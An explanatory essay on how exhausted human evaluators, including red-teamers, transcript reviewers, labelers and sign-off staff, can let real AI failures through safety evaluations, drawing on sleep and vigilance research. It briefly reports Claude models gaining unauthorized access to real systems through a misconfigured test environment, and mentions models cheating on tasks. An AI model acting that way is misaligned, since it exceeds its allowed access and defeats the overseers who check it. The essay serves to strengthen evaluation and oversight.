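# Keeping AI safety evaluations reliable when the human evaluators are exhausted

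## Where people work in an AI safety evaluation, and what strains them

An AI safety evaluation is a structured attempt to find out whether an AI model can cause harm, or tends to, and how badly. Companies evaluate the models they build, and outside organizations evaluate them too, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR. An evaluation ends in a safety verdict, which is a conclusion about the model such as "below the risk limit". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that its evaluations help it decide whether a model is ready to release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on.

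Software does much of the work. Scripts question the model, and an AI grader, a model that scores another model's output, marks many of the answers. People still write the tests, attack the model by hand, set the standard the grader follows, read the records and decide what the results mean. An evaluator is anyone whose judgement contributes to the verdict in one of these ways.

Evaluators lose sleep, work too long on the same task and run short of time. Here, "strain" means all three. We can see how strain could affect a verdict by going through one evaluation in order, looking at what a person decides at each step and what happens when that person lets a real failure through.

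### From the first test to the signature

Before anyone writes test questions, evaluators have to work out how the model might contribute to a harm such as a cyberattack, and which abilities would matter. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and its goal is to define in advance which results would put a model over a threshold. The institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a low score in one area is no evidence about the others. If a test writer forgets an area, the people who later read the results cannot make up for the missing test, however careful they are.

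The people running the tests choose the prompts, the tools the model may use and how much effort to put into drawing out its full ability. If they put in too little, the model looks weaker than it is. Setup mistakes can also do direct damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfigured outside test environment let Claude models onto the internet, where they gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. More often, the harm is less noticeable. The AI Security Institute runs quick automated tests first and moves on to slower, manual ones if the results look surprising or worrying. If the quick tests miss something, the slower ones may never be run, and the institute considers it an open question how often that would be a mistake.

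Red-teamers try to make the model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses before others do. Some work through a scenario with defined steps, such as a particular crime, while others start from a broad goal ("make a lot of money") and see how far the model will help. They must constantly decide which line of attack to pursue and when to drop it. At the AI Security Institute, this work takes so much human effort that testers usually try each scenario only once. If a tired expert gives up ten minutes too early, the result looks the same as if the model had really resisted. Public competitions can draw far more attackers than a small group of weapons or cyber specialists can provide. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations on its public results page, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

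Labelers decide whether single outputs count as failures under a written rubric. AI graders now do a large share of this work, but people have to provide examples of correct grading. The AI Security Institute calibrates its graders with scores from human experts. Anthropic advises evaluators to report how well the grader agrees with experts, to consider a grader other than the model under test, and to inspect a sample of transcripts by hand. A failure missed in routine labeling affects one item, but if a labeler habitually misses one kind of failure in the calibration set, the grader can repeat that error across thousands of items.

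A transcript is the full record of one test run. Transcripts can be long when the model works as an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agents act over many turns, calling tools and changing things as they go. The person reading the transcript has to judge whether the score matches what happened, including whether a failure came from a lack of skill or a crashed tool, and whether the model reached the goal honestly or cheated. The line that shows this may be one among hundreds. When the reader misses it, a harmful act is recorded as harmless, and the error remains unless someone has planned a second reading. Of all the stages, this one most resembles the work of radiologists and baggage screeners, whose errors researchers have studied for decades.

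Then someone writes up the results and decides which claims they support. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) borrows two questions from the scientific journal club, asking what the experimenters really measured and which claims the measurement supports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a published example of this stage, and it sets out its case as numbered claims, with a list of limitations and an overall assessment of risk. A writer can miss a gap in the argument here and turn "we found no failures in the areas we tested" into "there are no failures", and the reader of the report has no way to tell.

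Signing off means accepting or rejecting that conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the job as verifying or falsifying the developer's own safety claims; the AI Security Institute regarded the science as too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Either way, whoever signs off is the last person who can stop an earlier miss before it reaches the public. Fatigue can distort this decision, but so can a conflict of interest, which rest would not fix. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described what outside evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

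### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose a team has 10,000 transcripts from one model, 60 of which contain a real failure, and one reviewer reads them all. The prevalence, which is the share of transcripts with a real failure, is 0.6%. The team's limit is 50 failures per 10,000, so the model is over it, but the team doesn't know that yet. A miss is a real failure that the reviewer passes as fine. A false alarm is a harmless transcript that the reviewer flags. The hit rate is the share of real failures that the reviewer catches, or one minus the miss rate.

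In this illustrative example, a rested reviewer has a hit rate of 90% and a strained one has a hit rate of 75%, while both wrongly flag 5% of the harmless transcripts. The size of the drop to 75% is roughly based on a laboratory result on sleep loss.

| Reviewer | Real failures caught (hits) | Real failures passed (misses) | Harmless, flagged (false alarms) | Harmless, passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
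| Rested | 54 | 6 | 497 | 9,443 |
| Strained | 45 | 15 | 497 | 9,443 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that a colleague then checks every flagged transcript and removes all the false alarms without discarding any real failures. The rested reviewer's count is 54, which puts the model over the limit. The strained reviewer's count is 45, so the same model passes because of a difference of nine transcripts out of 10,000.

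Those counts are averages. If each failure is caught or missed independently of the others, the rested reviewer will still catch 50 or fewer about 7% of the time, and the strained reviewer will catch more than 50 a little under 5% of the time. In this example, strain changes the likely verdict but doesn't guarantee it.

A team lead would have trouble noticing the extra misses from the number of transcripts flagged. The rested reviewer flags 551 and the strained one 542, a drop of less than 2%, while misses rise from 6 to 15. The total barely changes because failures are so rare that about nine in ten flags are false alarms for either reviewer.

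An evaluator's decision threshold is how much evidence they want before flagging an item. A reviewer can catch fewer failures because their threshold has risen or because failures have become harder to tell from harmless items, and the number of false alarms helps to show which. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such judgements, treats the evidence in each item as a score that follows one bell curve for harmless items and another, shifted upward, for failures. If the curves have equal width, a rested reviewer who only became stricter until their hit rate fell to 75% would flag about 1.2% of the harmless transcripts, or about 120. The strained reviewer in the example still flags 497, so they have become worse at telling failures from harmless items.

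"When in doubt, flag it" is good advice for someone who has become too strict. The strained reviewer could follow it too, but under the same model would have to flag about 15% of the harmless transcripts to get back to a 90% hit rate. Someone would then have to read roughly 1,500 false alarms instead of 497.

### Three strains with three remedies

Sleep loss, long sessions and time pressure are different problems, but they often occur together because evaluators work longer days and sleep less as a release date approaches.

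Evaluators who are short of sleep are already tired when they read the first transcript of the morning. Coffee may mask the tiredness for a while, but only sleep removes it. A team lead can send people home, give the decision to someone who has slept, or postpone the signature until the next day.

Time on task is how long someone has been doing the same work since their last real break. A reviewer who slept nine hours can still read poorly after three hours of near-identical transcripts. The natural remedy is a break or a change of work.

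Time pressure limits how long an evaluator can spend on each item, even if the evaluator is well rested. One person with 10,000 transcripts and a 40-hour week has 14.4 seconds for each. Five people splitting the work would have 72 seconds per transcript. A team that can't add readers has to read fewer transcripts and claim less, move the deadline, or do more of the work before testing starts. Evaluators at the AI Security Institute often face short testing windows, so staff design the tests, review them and draft the report before they get access to the model.

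A remedy may not help if it doesn't address the cause of the strain. Ten-minute breaks do little for a team that slept four hours. Giving a rushed team the morning off without extending the deadline leaves them with less time for the same work.

### Working conditions in 2025 and 2026

Public knowledge of how evaluators actually work comes mostly from journalists, and mostly from people who would not give their names.

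TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder, not easier* (2026) relays an August 2026 BBC report on working hours at AI companies. Some unnamed employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. An unnamed former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025, described working at least 70 hours most weeks, with weekend shifts to catch up or check that nothing had broken. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to the BBC. Amin Shali, who left Google in May 2026, said that failures in internal systems often kept engineers working through the night, and that he had slept better since leaving.

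A 90-hour work week leaves 78 other hours, or about eleven a day. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has three left for meals, travel and everything else. People can work such a week without losing sleep, but it seems unlikely that many manage it for weeks on end.

The other report, which is closer to the subject, is a Financial Times story of 22 September 2026 about the AI Security Institute, whose staff test advanced models from outside the companies. The Korean newspaper Electronic Times summarized it in 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"). Several of the institute's employees had taken leave for mental health reasons or received professional counseling. Four unnamed people with knowledge of the matter cited the intense testing before each new model's release and the speed at which AI was advancing and spreading. Better scheduling could ease the testing load, but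 it would not remove dread about the technology itself, which may well also make people lose sleep.

The strain on outside evaluators depends partly on when they get access to a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recounts that until recently they often tested the final version shortly before release. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to receive access like that of employees. Earlier access could spread the work over months, but it could also draw outside evaluators into the same 90-hour pushes as everyone else. Apollo Research has already warned that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources.

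These reports make it reasonable to plan for strained evaluators, but they don't show that evaluators are making more errors. None of them gives a hit rate for either rested or strained evaluators. The BBC's sources were lab staff in general, and TechSpot's account does not separate those who test models for safety from those who build them. The Financial Times story is about evaluators, but it covers their health, and leave and counseling are not direct evidence of how many failures they miss. The reports also rely on a handful of people who chose to talk to a reporter, so they can't show how common such weeks are.

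## What sleep loss does to error detection

How alert people are at a given hour depends mostly on sleep pressure, which builds while they are awake and falls while they sleep, and on the body clock, which has a cycle of about 24.2 hours and makes them sleepier at night. Laboratories can separate the two effects by giving volunteers artificial days. One three-week protocol used a sleep-wake cycle of almost 43 hours, too long for the body clock to adjust to, so the biological night fell early in some waking periods and late in others.

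The body clock has little visible effect during the day in someone who has slept well. *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, a laboratory study, reports that rested participants performed about equally well throughout the 16 hours after waking. Participants who had stayed up for 21 hours, into the early morning, were sleepier, less vigilant and slower to process information. By then, both sleep pressure and the body clock were making them sleepy. An evaluator who got up at eight and is still reading transcripts at five the next morning has also been awake for 21 hours.

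Sleepy people have lapses, in which their attention drops out for a moment and comes back, rather than simply slowing down by a steady amount. Researchers usually count lapses with the psychomotor vigilance test, which Basner and Dinges (2011) describe in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss* as one of the most widely used measures of alertness. The participant watches a display, often for ten minutes, and presses a button whenever a signal appears, at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* counts a response that takes between half a second and three seconds as a lapse, and a longer one as a microsleep.

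*Effects of Shift Work on the Postural and Psychomotor Performance* (Narciso, Barela and colleagues, 2016) reports reaction-time tests of 20 sleep-laboratory technicians before and after a 12-hour night shift. By the second test, they had been awake for 21 hours on average. Their mean reaction time rose by about an eighth, from 250 to 281 milliseconds, while their lapses rose more than fivefold, from 0.60 to 3.15 per test. A ten-minute test has roughly a hundred signals, so even after the shift the technicians responded normally to about 97 of them. A manager who tracked only average speed would have seen little wrong. The lapses also varied so much between technicians that a few people may account for much of the rise. The study had no day-shift group for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the work from the effect of being awake all night.

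### A night without sleep

The 75% hit rate in the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts comes from *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Object-Selective Attention* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2010). Twenty-three students in Singapore lay in a brain scanner and watched a stream of mostly scrambled pictures. In some blocks they had to press a button when a face appeared, in others when a house did, and about one picture in twelve was a target. Each student took the test once at about 8 a.m. after a normal night's sleep and once at 6 a.m. after a night awake.

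The share of targets the students detected fell from 91% to 75%. Their false alarm rate went from 4.1% to 5.0%, a difference small enough to be chance, and their mean response time hardly changed (574 against 593 milliseconds). A research assistant prompted them over an intercom if they failed to respond twice in a row or closed their eyes for more than three seconds, so people working alone might do worse.

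Lapses may not explain all of this. If tired students either looked as carefully as before or didn't take in the picture at all, they would have had to not take in about 17% of the pictures for their hit rate to fall from 91% to 75%. False alarms would then have dropped slightly too, to about 3.4%. They didn't, so the students may also have judged some of the pictures they did see less well. The difference matters because the advice "when in doubt, flag it" doesn't help a reviewer who never took in the crucial line and so has no doubts about it.

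Searching luggage is closer to what a transcript reviewer does, because the target is hidden among other things. In *Effects of night work, sleep loss and time on task*, Basner and colleagues (2008) had 24 volunteers examine simulated X-ray images of bags, 200 at a time, every two hours over five days. A quarter of the bags held a gun or a knife. At one point the volunteers stayed awake for 35 hours. During the night, false alarms rose and the volunteers became worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. They didn't miss significantly more weapons that night, but they did miss more the next day.

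That delay is a concern for anyone planning an evaluation, because a team could check its overnight work, find no extra misses, and keep the same people on for the morning sign-off, which is when the luggage volunteers began to miss weapons. Those volunteers were not professional screeners, though, and weapons were far more common in their bags than failures are in most sets of transcripts. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM, 2007) announced a study of rarer targets, in which 31 healthy people took a search test every two hours over 36 hours, and reported that sleep loss can impair the detection of rare targets as well.

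*Acute Sleep Deprivation and Circadian Misalignment* (Santhi, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) studied visual search in people switching from day to night work. Eighteen people worked four simulated day shifts and then three night shifts from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. They had been awake for 17 hours when the first night shift began. During every shift, they searched displays of 10 to 40 items for a target, such as a 5 among mirror-image 2s. Varying the number of items let the researchers separate the time people spent on each item from the time they needed to decide and press a key.

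At night the participants spent less time on each item and were less accurate. In the harder search, accuracy was worst on the first night, when participants also had three times as many lapses on the vigilance test as they did during the day. Total response times didn't reveal the hurried searching, because the other steps took as long as before or longer. Participants were shown their speed and accuracy after every trial, but they still didn't slow down enough to make up for the errors. By the third night, after a scheduled eight-hour sleep during the day, accuracy and lapses were still worse than on day shifts.

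If transcript reviewers behave the same way, they will skim at night but still spend a normal amount of time on each transcript, so logged reading times will be a poor safeguard.

Evidence from a real airport is more reassuring. Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, analyzed about four million responses from 1,437 security officers. The airport's software occasionally shows an officer a bag containing a fake threat, which let the researchers measure detection. Officers caught 95% of the fake threats overall, with no significant difference between night shifts and standard morning shifts. The false alarm rate was 0.31 percentage points higher on night shifts, a relative increase of 2%. The researchers put the rise in the laboratory luggage experiment at 16%.

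The officers had several advantages over an evaluation team in its last week before a release. They were trained for the task, typically spent about 20 minutes at a time on the images, and often worked similar shifts on consecutive days, with national limits on how many nights they could work in a row. The researchers had no record of how long anyone had slept. Their result suggests that people who regularly work nights under such conditions can keep up their hit rate, but it is much weaker evidence about evaluators who worked all day and then didn't go to bed.

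None of these findings gives a single figure for how many more failures a tired reviewer will miss. The latest review, *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1* (Chmiel and Nadobnik, 2026), examined 82 studies of the brain's electrical responses after total sleep loss and found their methods too varied to combine the results into one effect size. The brain's first responses to a sight or sound often persisted, though they could become slower and less stable. Later responses, which are associated with evaluating what one has perceived, were typically delayed and weaker. Some studies found changes in the brain even when performance was only modestly worse. Most samples were small groups of healthy young adults. A team that wants to know how much its own reviewers' hit rate drops will have to measure it, since the 16-point drop in the Singapore experiment comes from 23 students doing one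 task at six in the morning.

### Short nights

Evaluators probably go to bed late far more often than they skip a night's sleep. Researchers have studied single short nights much less than total sleep loss, and the results are less consistent. *Novel Measures to Assess the Effects of Partial Sleep Deprivation* (Gosselin, De Koninck and Campbell, 2017) compared the two using memory tasks that required sustained attention. The first study tested 12 students after a night without sleep, and the second tested a larger group after four hours of sleep. Detection became less accurate in both studies, but effects on particular kinds of memory were clearer after total sleep loss.

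In *Does One Night of Short Sleep Matter?*, Wüst, Capdevila and colleagues pooled experiments that compared normal sleep with a single night at least two hours shorter, and found lower alertness the day after the short night. *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test* reports a similar pattern in more than 95,000 alertness tests taken by air medical crews. At the start of a shift, crew members failed 1.99% of the tests on average, but 4.52% if they had slept less than four hours in the past day. Their risk of failing more than doubled, but they still passed over 95% of the tests. One bad night is therefore a reason to keep someone away from a decisive judgement if a rested colleague can make it, but a weaker reason to throw out a whole day's work.

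Repeated short nights impair people more than a single one. In one experiment, researchers allowed healthy adults four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks. In a companion experiment, they kept others awake for three nights. The two experiments had 48 participants in total. People limited to four or six hours got steadily worse at every cognitive task, and by the end of the two weeks their deficits matched those of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep.

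Across the conditions, lapses rose nearly in proportion to the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Someone who sleeps six hours a night is awake for 18, which adds a little over two hours to that total each day and about 30 hours in two weeks. The weeks-long pushes that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees described to the BBC seem more likely to cause this gradual sleep loss than to cause a single night without sleep.

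But sleep loss doesn't always reduce accuracy. Safety+Health's *Lack of sleep slows down workers* describes an experiment in which 12 people slept about 5.5 hours a night for three weeks. They became slower at visual searches but remained as accurate as before. They may have stayed accurate by slowing down, which reviewers can't do if a deadline fixes how long they can spend on each transcript. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

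Sleep over the past two weeks therefore matters for planning, as well as last night's sleep. A reviewer who has slept six hours a night since the model arrived may need more attention than one who had a single terrible night, even though the second probably looks worse.

### Why a tired reviewer's confidence is weak evidence

The easiest check a team lead can make is to ask people whether they are fit to carry on. After a sleepless night, they will probably admit they are tired. The students tested by Lim and colleagues rated their sleepiness at 8.4 on a nine-point scale, up from 4.7 when rested.

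After many short nights, people's ratings of their own sleepiness become a less reliable guide to their performance. In the two-week experiment, participants felt sleepier at first, but their ratings then rose only slightly while their performance kept falling. The ratings didn't clearly differ between people getting four hours of sleep and those getting six. The 12 people in the three-week study felt only slightly more tired despite being significantly slower. Among the night-shift technicians, Narciso and colleagues found no significant link between how sleepy people felt and how many lapses they had, although a link could easily go undetected in a sample of 20.

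Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, concluded that some people are consistently more vulnerable to sleep loss than others, and that this difference is a stable, trait-like one. A colleague who claims to manage well on five hours of sleep could therefore be right, but people who are wrong about this may feel the same way. Someone who copes well on one task may still do poorly on another.

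Even people who know they are tired may not know which of their judgements to distrust. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues studied 36 military personnel who stayed awake for about 24 hours (*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, 2025). The participants searched simulated sonar scans of the sea floor for threats and rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5. An automated system marked possible targets in every late session.

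Their hit rate stayed close to 79%, and they finished sooner, in 73 minutes on average instead of 103. But their confidence became less reliable as a sign of whether they were right. On a scale where 0.5 means confidence carries no information and 1 means it separates right from wrong perfectly, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.70. They were as confident as before in their correct detections but more confident in their false alarms, where the average rating rose from 2.1 to 2.5.

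That decline is modest, and the experiment can't show how much the automated cues helped, because nobody worked tired without them. But the ratings covered only objects that participants had marked. A reviewer whose attention lapses at the crucial line of a transcript may pass it feeling quite sure that it was harmless, and ratings of flagged items won't reveal the mistake.

A team choosing transcripts for a second reading should therefore not rely on the first reader to say which ones felt uncertain. It can instead use records of when and how long each reviewer last slept, which are easy to keep and don't depend on reviewers' insight into their own performance.

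### From pictures to transcripts

All of these detection tests use pictures, sounds or simple displays, and most require a decision within seconds. Someone reading a long transcript has to keep track of a whole run, and none of the experiments above tested reasoning over long texts, in either rested or sleep-deprived people.

A lapse could have a smaller effect than in the picture tests, because text stays on the screen. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a reader would miss about a dozen words during a three-second microsleep. A reader who notices the gap can go back. But if the sentences on either side still make sense together, the reader may not notice, and the missed words could be the command that shows the model cheating.

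Honn, Morris and colleagues (2023) note in *Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance during a Change Signal Task* that sleep-deprived people can generally still understand the meaning of words well, but their ability to respond to unexpected changes is especially vulnerable. If the same is true of reading transcripts, a tired evaluator might summarize a run quite well and still miss the moment when the model departs from its task.

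In their own experiment, they kept 13 adults awake for 62 hours and let 13 others sleep. Participants pressed a key to match an arrow, and had to switch keys if a second arrow appeared pointing the other way. The program adjusted the timing so that rested people would get about half of the hard switches wrong and only about 4% of the easy ones. Sleep-deprived participants made more errors than usual on the easy switches but not on the hard ones. Pressing arrow keys is very different from reviewing transcripts, but a team that tests its tired reviewers should include some obvious failures among the subtle ones.

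The gap is even wider for red-teamers and for whoever signs off, because their main task isn't searching finished material for failures. A hit rate for faces, knives or sonar targets can't be converted into an error rate for their decisions.

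## What long sessions do to reviewers and labelers

The classic evidence that people get worse over a long session comes from the Second World War, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more jumps after about 30 minutes, and Mackworth recommended half an hour as the limit for such work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) recounts this history along with a 1944 Air Force report, in which radar operators got worse after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and after 45 minutes of searching for aircraft.

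Psychologists call the decline in detection during long, monotonous tasks the vigilance decrement, and they have reproduced it many times. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, cite a study in which detection fell by 15% within the first half hour of a monotonous task. If the same decline applied to reading transcripts, someone who read for four hours without a real break would spend the last three and a half hours detecting less than they did at the start.

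Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where nobody gets hurt if a participant misses a signal. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, but only four of real work. The 1944 radar report was one of them. In another, researchers mixed simulated signals into live air traffic for 16 radar operators and saw no decline. A third compared airport screeners who worked their usual 20 minutes with screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked. Both groups caught the same share of fake threats, although there were signs of a decline when the bags came quickly. The fourth, a Norwegian study of breast cancer screening, found a small decline.

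### A million mammograms

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then ran a much larger test, using records from 46 English screening centers. 360 experts examined mammograms from 1,069,566 women, with two experts judging each woman's images. This work resembles transcript review because the reader searches a large amount of harmless material for something rare, and the correct answer often becomes known later. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and another 2,046 developed symptoms that led to a diagnosis within three years, so the prevalence was about 1% and screening's hit rate was about 81%.

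The researchers measured time on task by each expert's place in a session, counting from the last gap of at least 20 minutes without a decision. They looked at up to 200 women in a row, which takes most experts more than two hours. They found no significant change in the hit rate, but the share of women recalled for further tests fell steadily, from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% at the 100th woman and 3.24% at the 200th. In a program that screens two million women a year, the full drop amounts to 28,400 recalls, nearly all of them false alarms. The experts also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55.

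This pattern could arise without any change in the experts, for instance if the women at the start of a list had more suspicious mammograms. But in half of the trial that produced the data, the two experts read the same list in opposite orders, and recalls and reading times fell over the session in both orders. The experts who chose long sessions might also have been quicker and less inclined to recall women in the first place. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only sessions above a given length, for many different lengths, and found the decline each time. Experts could also have put difficult cases aside for later, but the trial software recorded when they did, and the results were the same with or without those cases.

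These checks make it hard to explain away the drop in recalls. The finding about the hit rate is less certain than the size of the study suggests, because cancers are rare even among a million women. For every five additional women in a session, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by an estimated factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over the forty such steps in a session of 200 women, that is a fall of about 8% in cancers detected, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The study rules out a collapse after half an hour, but it doesn't rule out a modest decline over a long session.

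The Norwegian study covered 610,104 women and 148 radiologists. Over the first 100 cases of a session, the number of cancers caught fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or 5%, while false alarms fell by 19%. The English study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated a fall of about 4% in cancers caught over the first 100 cases, so the two studies may well have observed the same effect, with only the Norwegian one measuring it precisely enough to call it significant. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, however, present the Norwegian result as partly contradicting their own. The Norwegian study is limited because it didn't count the cancers that radiologists missed, and it didn't check whether they moved hard cases or whether women at higher risk came first.

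In both countries, the experts seem to have become stricter about what they flagged, rather than worse at seeing signs of cancer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favor this explanation, and suggest that English experts recall so many women at the start of a session that a higher decision threshold mostly spares women with minimal signs of cancer from recall. But the higher threshold probably still causes experts to miss some cancers. Suppose an expert catches 80% of cancers at the start of a session. Under the signal detection model from the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, a threshold rise large enough to explain the drop in recalls would lower that rate to about 74%, a relative loss of 7%, which is close to the best estimate from the English data.

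Several things may explain why these experts held up so much better than Mackworth's observers. The double jump of the clock hand was over in a moment, so anyone whose attention lapsed missed it permanently, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert has finished with it. The experts also chose when to take breaks, and they knew that a woman's health depended on what they saw.

The experts' freedom to stop also limits what the study can show. An expert who felt their concentration slipping after 80 women could take a break, and the remaining women on the list would then count as the start of a new session. The data therefore describe people who carried on because they felt able to, and can't be used to judge how well the others would have done if a deadline had forced them to continue.

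Transcripts also stay on the screen, and reviewers can usually read at their own pace. On this evidence, a team shouldn't assume that a reviewer is unreliable after half an hour. It should expect reviewers to flag fewer transcripts as a session goes on, and shouldn't take the drop as a sign that the model behaved better in the transcripts reviewers read last.

### When failures are rare

The English researchers borrowed their explanation from work on a different problem, the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the model that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues use, a searcher decides whether an item is a target and whether to keep looking. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up sooner.

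*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes how eye tracking can distinguish between never looking at a weapon and looking straight at it without recognizing it. Giving up early leads to the first error, and wanting more evidence leads to the second. Airport screeners often spend only about six seconds on a bag, which leaves them open to both. A transcript reviewer can make the same errors by stopping at line 300 and missing an odd command at line 340, or by reading the command and deciding it is probably part of the task.

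Drowsiness is another possible explanation. A search in which nothing happens is boring, and bored people may pay less attention. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) designed experiments that help to separate these causes. In the first, 44 students watched 35 disks that kept changing color, and pressed a key whenever one turned green for two seconds. One 15-minute session had 60 green disks, or one every 15 seconds, and the other had 10, or one every 90 seconds. The students missed a larger share of the green disks when they were rare, and reacted more slowly to those they caught.

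The extra misses can't be explained by students giving up early or pressing a "nothing here" button out of habit, because the display never stopped and there was no such button. In another experiment, participants looked for two kinds of target at once, one rarer than the other, and missed the rarer kind more often. A general loss of alertness can't account for the difference, because the same people were watching the same screen during the same minutes. Chan and Chan also tested alertness separately, by having participants detect flashes, and found that it didn't differ between sessions with frequent targets and sessions with rare ones.

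So rest and breaks may not cure the prevalence effect, because it can appear in people who are as alert as ever. Transcript reviewers are probably more exposed to it than the students were. Suppose five people split the 10,000 transcripts from the earlier example, 60 of which contain a failure, and spend 72 seconds on each. Each reviewer will see a failure about once every three hours and twenty minutes. If only three of the 60 failures are of the most dangerous kind, most reviewers will see at most one of those in a 40-hour week. The experiment with two kinds of target suggests that reviewers are most likely to miss the rarest failures.

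When failures are rare, trying to avoid mistakes can make a reviewer much stricter about what to flag. The rested reviewer from the earlier example had a hit rate of 90%. If that reviewer wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best threshold would give a hit rate of about 93% if half of the transcripts contained a failure, but only 39% if 0.6% did.

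| Reviewer's aim | Failures caught (of 60) | Misses | False alarms | Total mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch 90% of failures | 54 | 6 | 497 | 503 |
| Make as few mistakes as possible | 23 | 37 | 7 | 44 |

The second reviewer makes less than a tenth as many mistakes but is useless for the purpose. The first reviewer's threshold is better than the second's if a miss is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and it is the best possible threshold if a miss is nearly a hundred times as bad. Most teams would probably agree that a miss is far worse, but reviewers will learn to flag less if a manager ranks them by overall accuracy or complains whenever a flag turns out to be harmless.

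Experience can have a similar effect. Donnelly and colleagues discuss experiments in which people could use color to guide their search. People relied on color much less when many items of the target's color turned out to be harmless. Similarly, a reviewer who begins the week by checking every use of a password may stop after the first hundred innocent ones, even though a stolen password would show up as one of these uses.

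### Labels that drift toward "fine"

Labelers make quicker judgements than transcript reviewers, and far more of them. Some of the best data on what happens to them over a session come from Microsoft, which pays people to rate web pages for its search engine, Bing. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analyzed several hundred thousand of these ratings, converted to a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (perfect). The raters had passed a qualifying test, auditors checked their work, and Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

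Their ratings still rose by 1.09 points for every hour they worked. They spent less time on each page as a session went on, and their consecutive ratings became more alike. Thomas and colleagues interpret this as fatigue. A rater is supposed to check several qualities of a page, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume the page is good enough. The researchers acknowledge that the interface may also have made the higher ratings easier to click.

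A shift of one point an hour matters because two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. AI safety evaluations have the same problem. If labelers grade the old model's outputs in the morning and the new model's in the afternoon, the new model may look safer because the labelers have become more lenient. Mixing the two sets of outputs at random avoids this and takes almost no extra effort.

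Tiredness doesn't always make people lenient, however. Bing's raters gave much lower ratings between 2 and 6 a.m. than at any other time, and their highest in the morning and early afternoon. Thomas and colleagues suggest that mood, which also varies over the day, may be part of the reason. A team therefore can't correct for strain by adding a fixed amount to every late label, since a long session and a late hour may shift ratings in opposite directions.

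Judgements of harmful language drift too. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports an experiment in which people became less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive the more tweets they had already labeled. The effect was statistically significant but small. People may have tired of the task, got used to the language, or learned to tell real hatred from ordinary rudeness. The later labels would be better than the earlier ones only in the last case.

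Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, similarly found that food-safety inspectors cite fewer violations later in the day. The inspectors may be missing violations or noticing them and letting them go, and the drop in citations doesn't show which. Writing up a violation takes time, so an inspector who wants to get home has a reason not to do it. Evaluators may feel something similar, even when wide awake, if every flag means filling in a form and defending the decision in a meeting.

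In each of these cases, people drifted toward the answer that requires no further action. The mammography studies suggest that this drift need not do serious harm, since most of the flags that disappeared were false alarms. But those studies could check the experts' decisions against later diagnoses. The studies of search ratings, hateful tweets and food inspections had no such record, so they can't show how many of the missing flags were real. A safety team won't know either unless it checks, for instance by slipping some earlier items back into the queue.

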